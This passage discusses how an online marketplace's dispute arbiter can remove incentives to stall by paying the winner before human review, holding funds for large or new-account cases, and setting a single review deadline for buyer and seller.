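The arbiter can remove the reward for delay by deciding first and paying the winner while a person reviews the decision. If it found for the buyer, she has her $100 and no reason to give up, and the seller wants the review to be quick. This works better than refusing review requests that give no reason, because sellers can learn to write plausible ones. The marketplace could still refuse such requests, and it should let urgent cases go first. For large sums or new accounts, where the marketplace might never recover the money from a buyer who loses the review, it can hold the money itself. That ties up an honest seller's cash for a few weeks, so the marketplace should pay him interest if he wins.

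A buyer who has already been paid and expects to lose the review also has a reason to stall, for instance by promising a video that never arrives. The reviewer should therefore set one deadline for both sides and decide on whatever is in the file by then.
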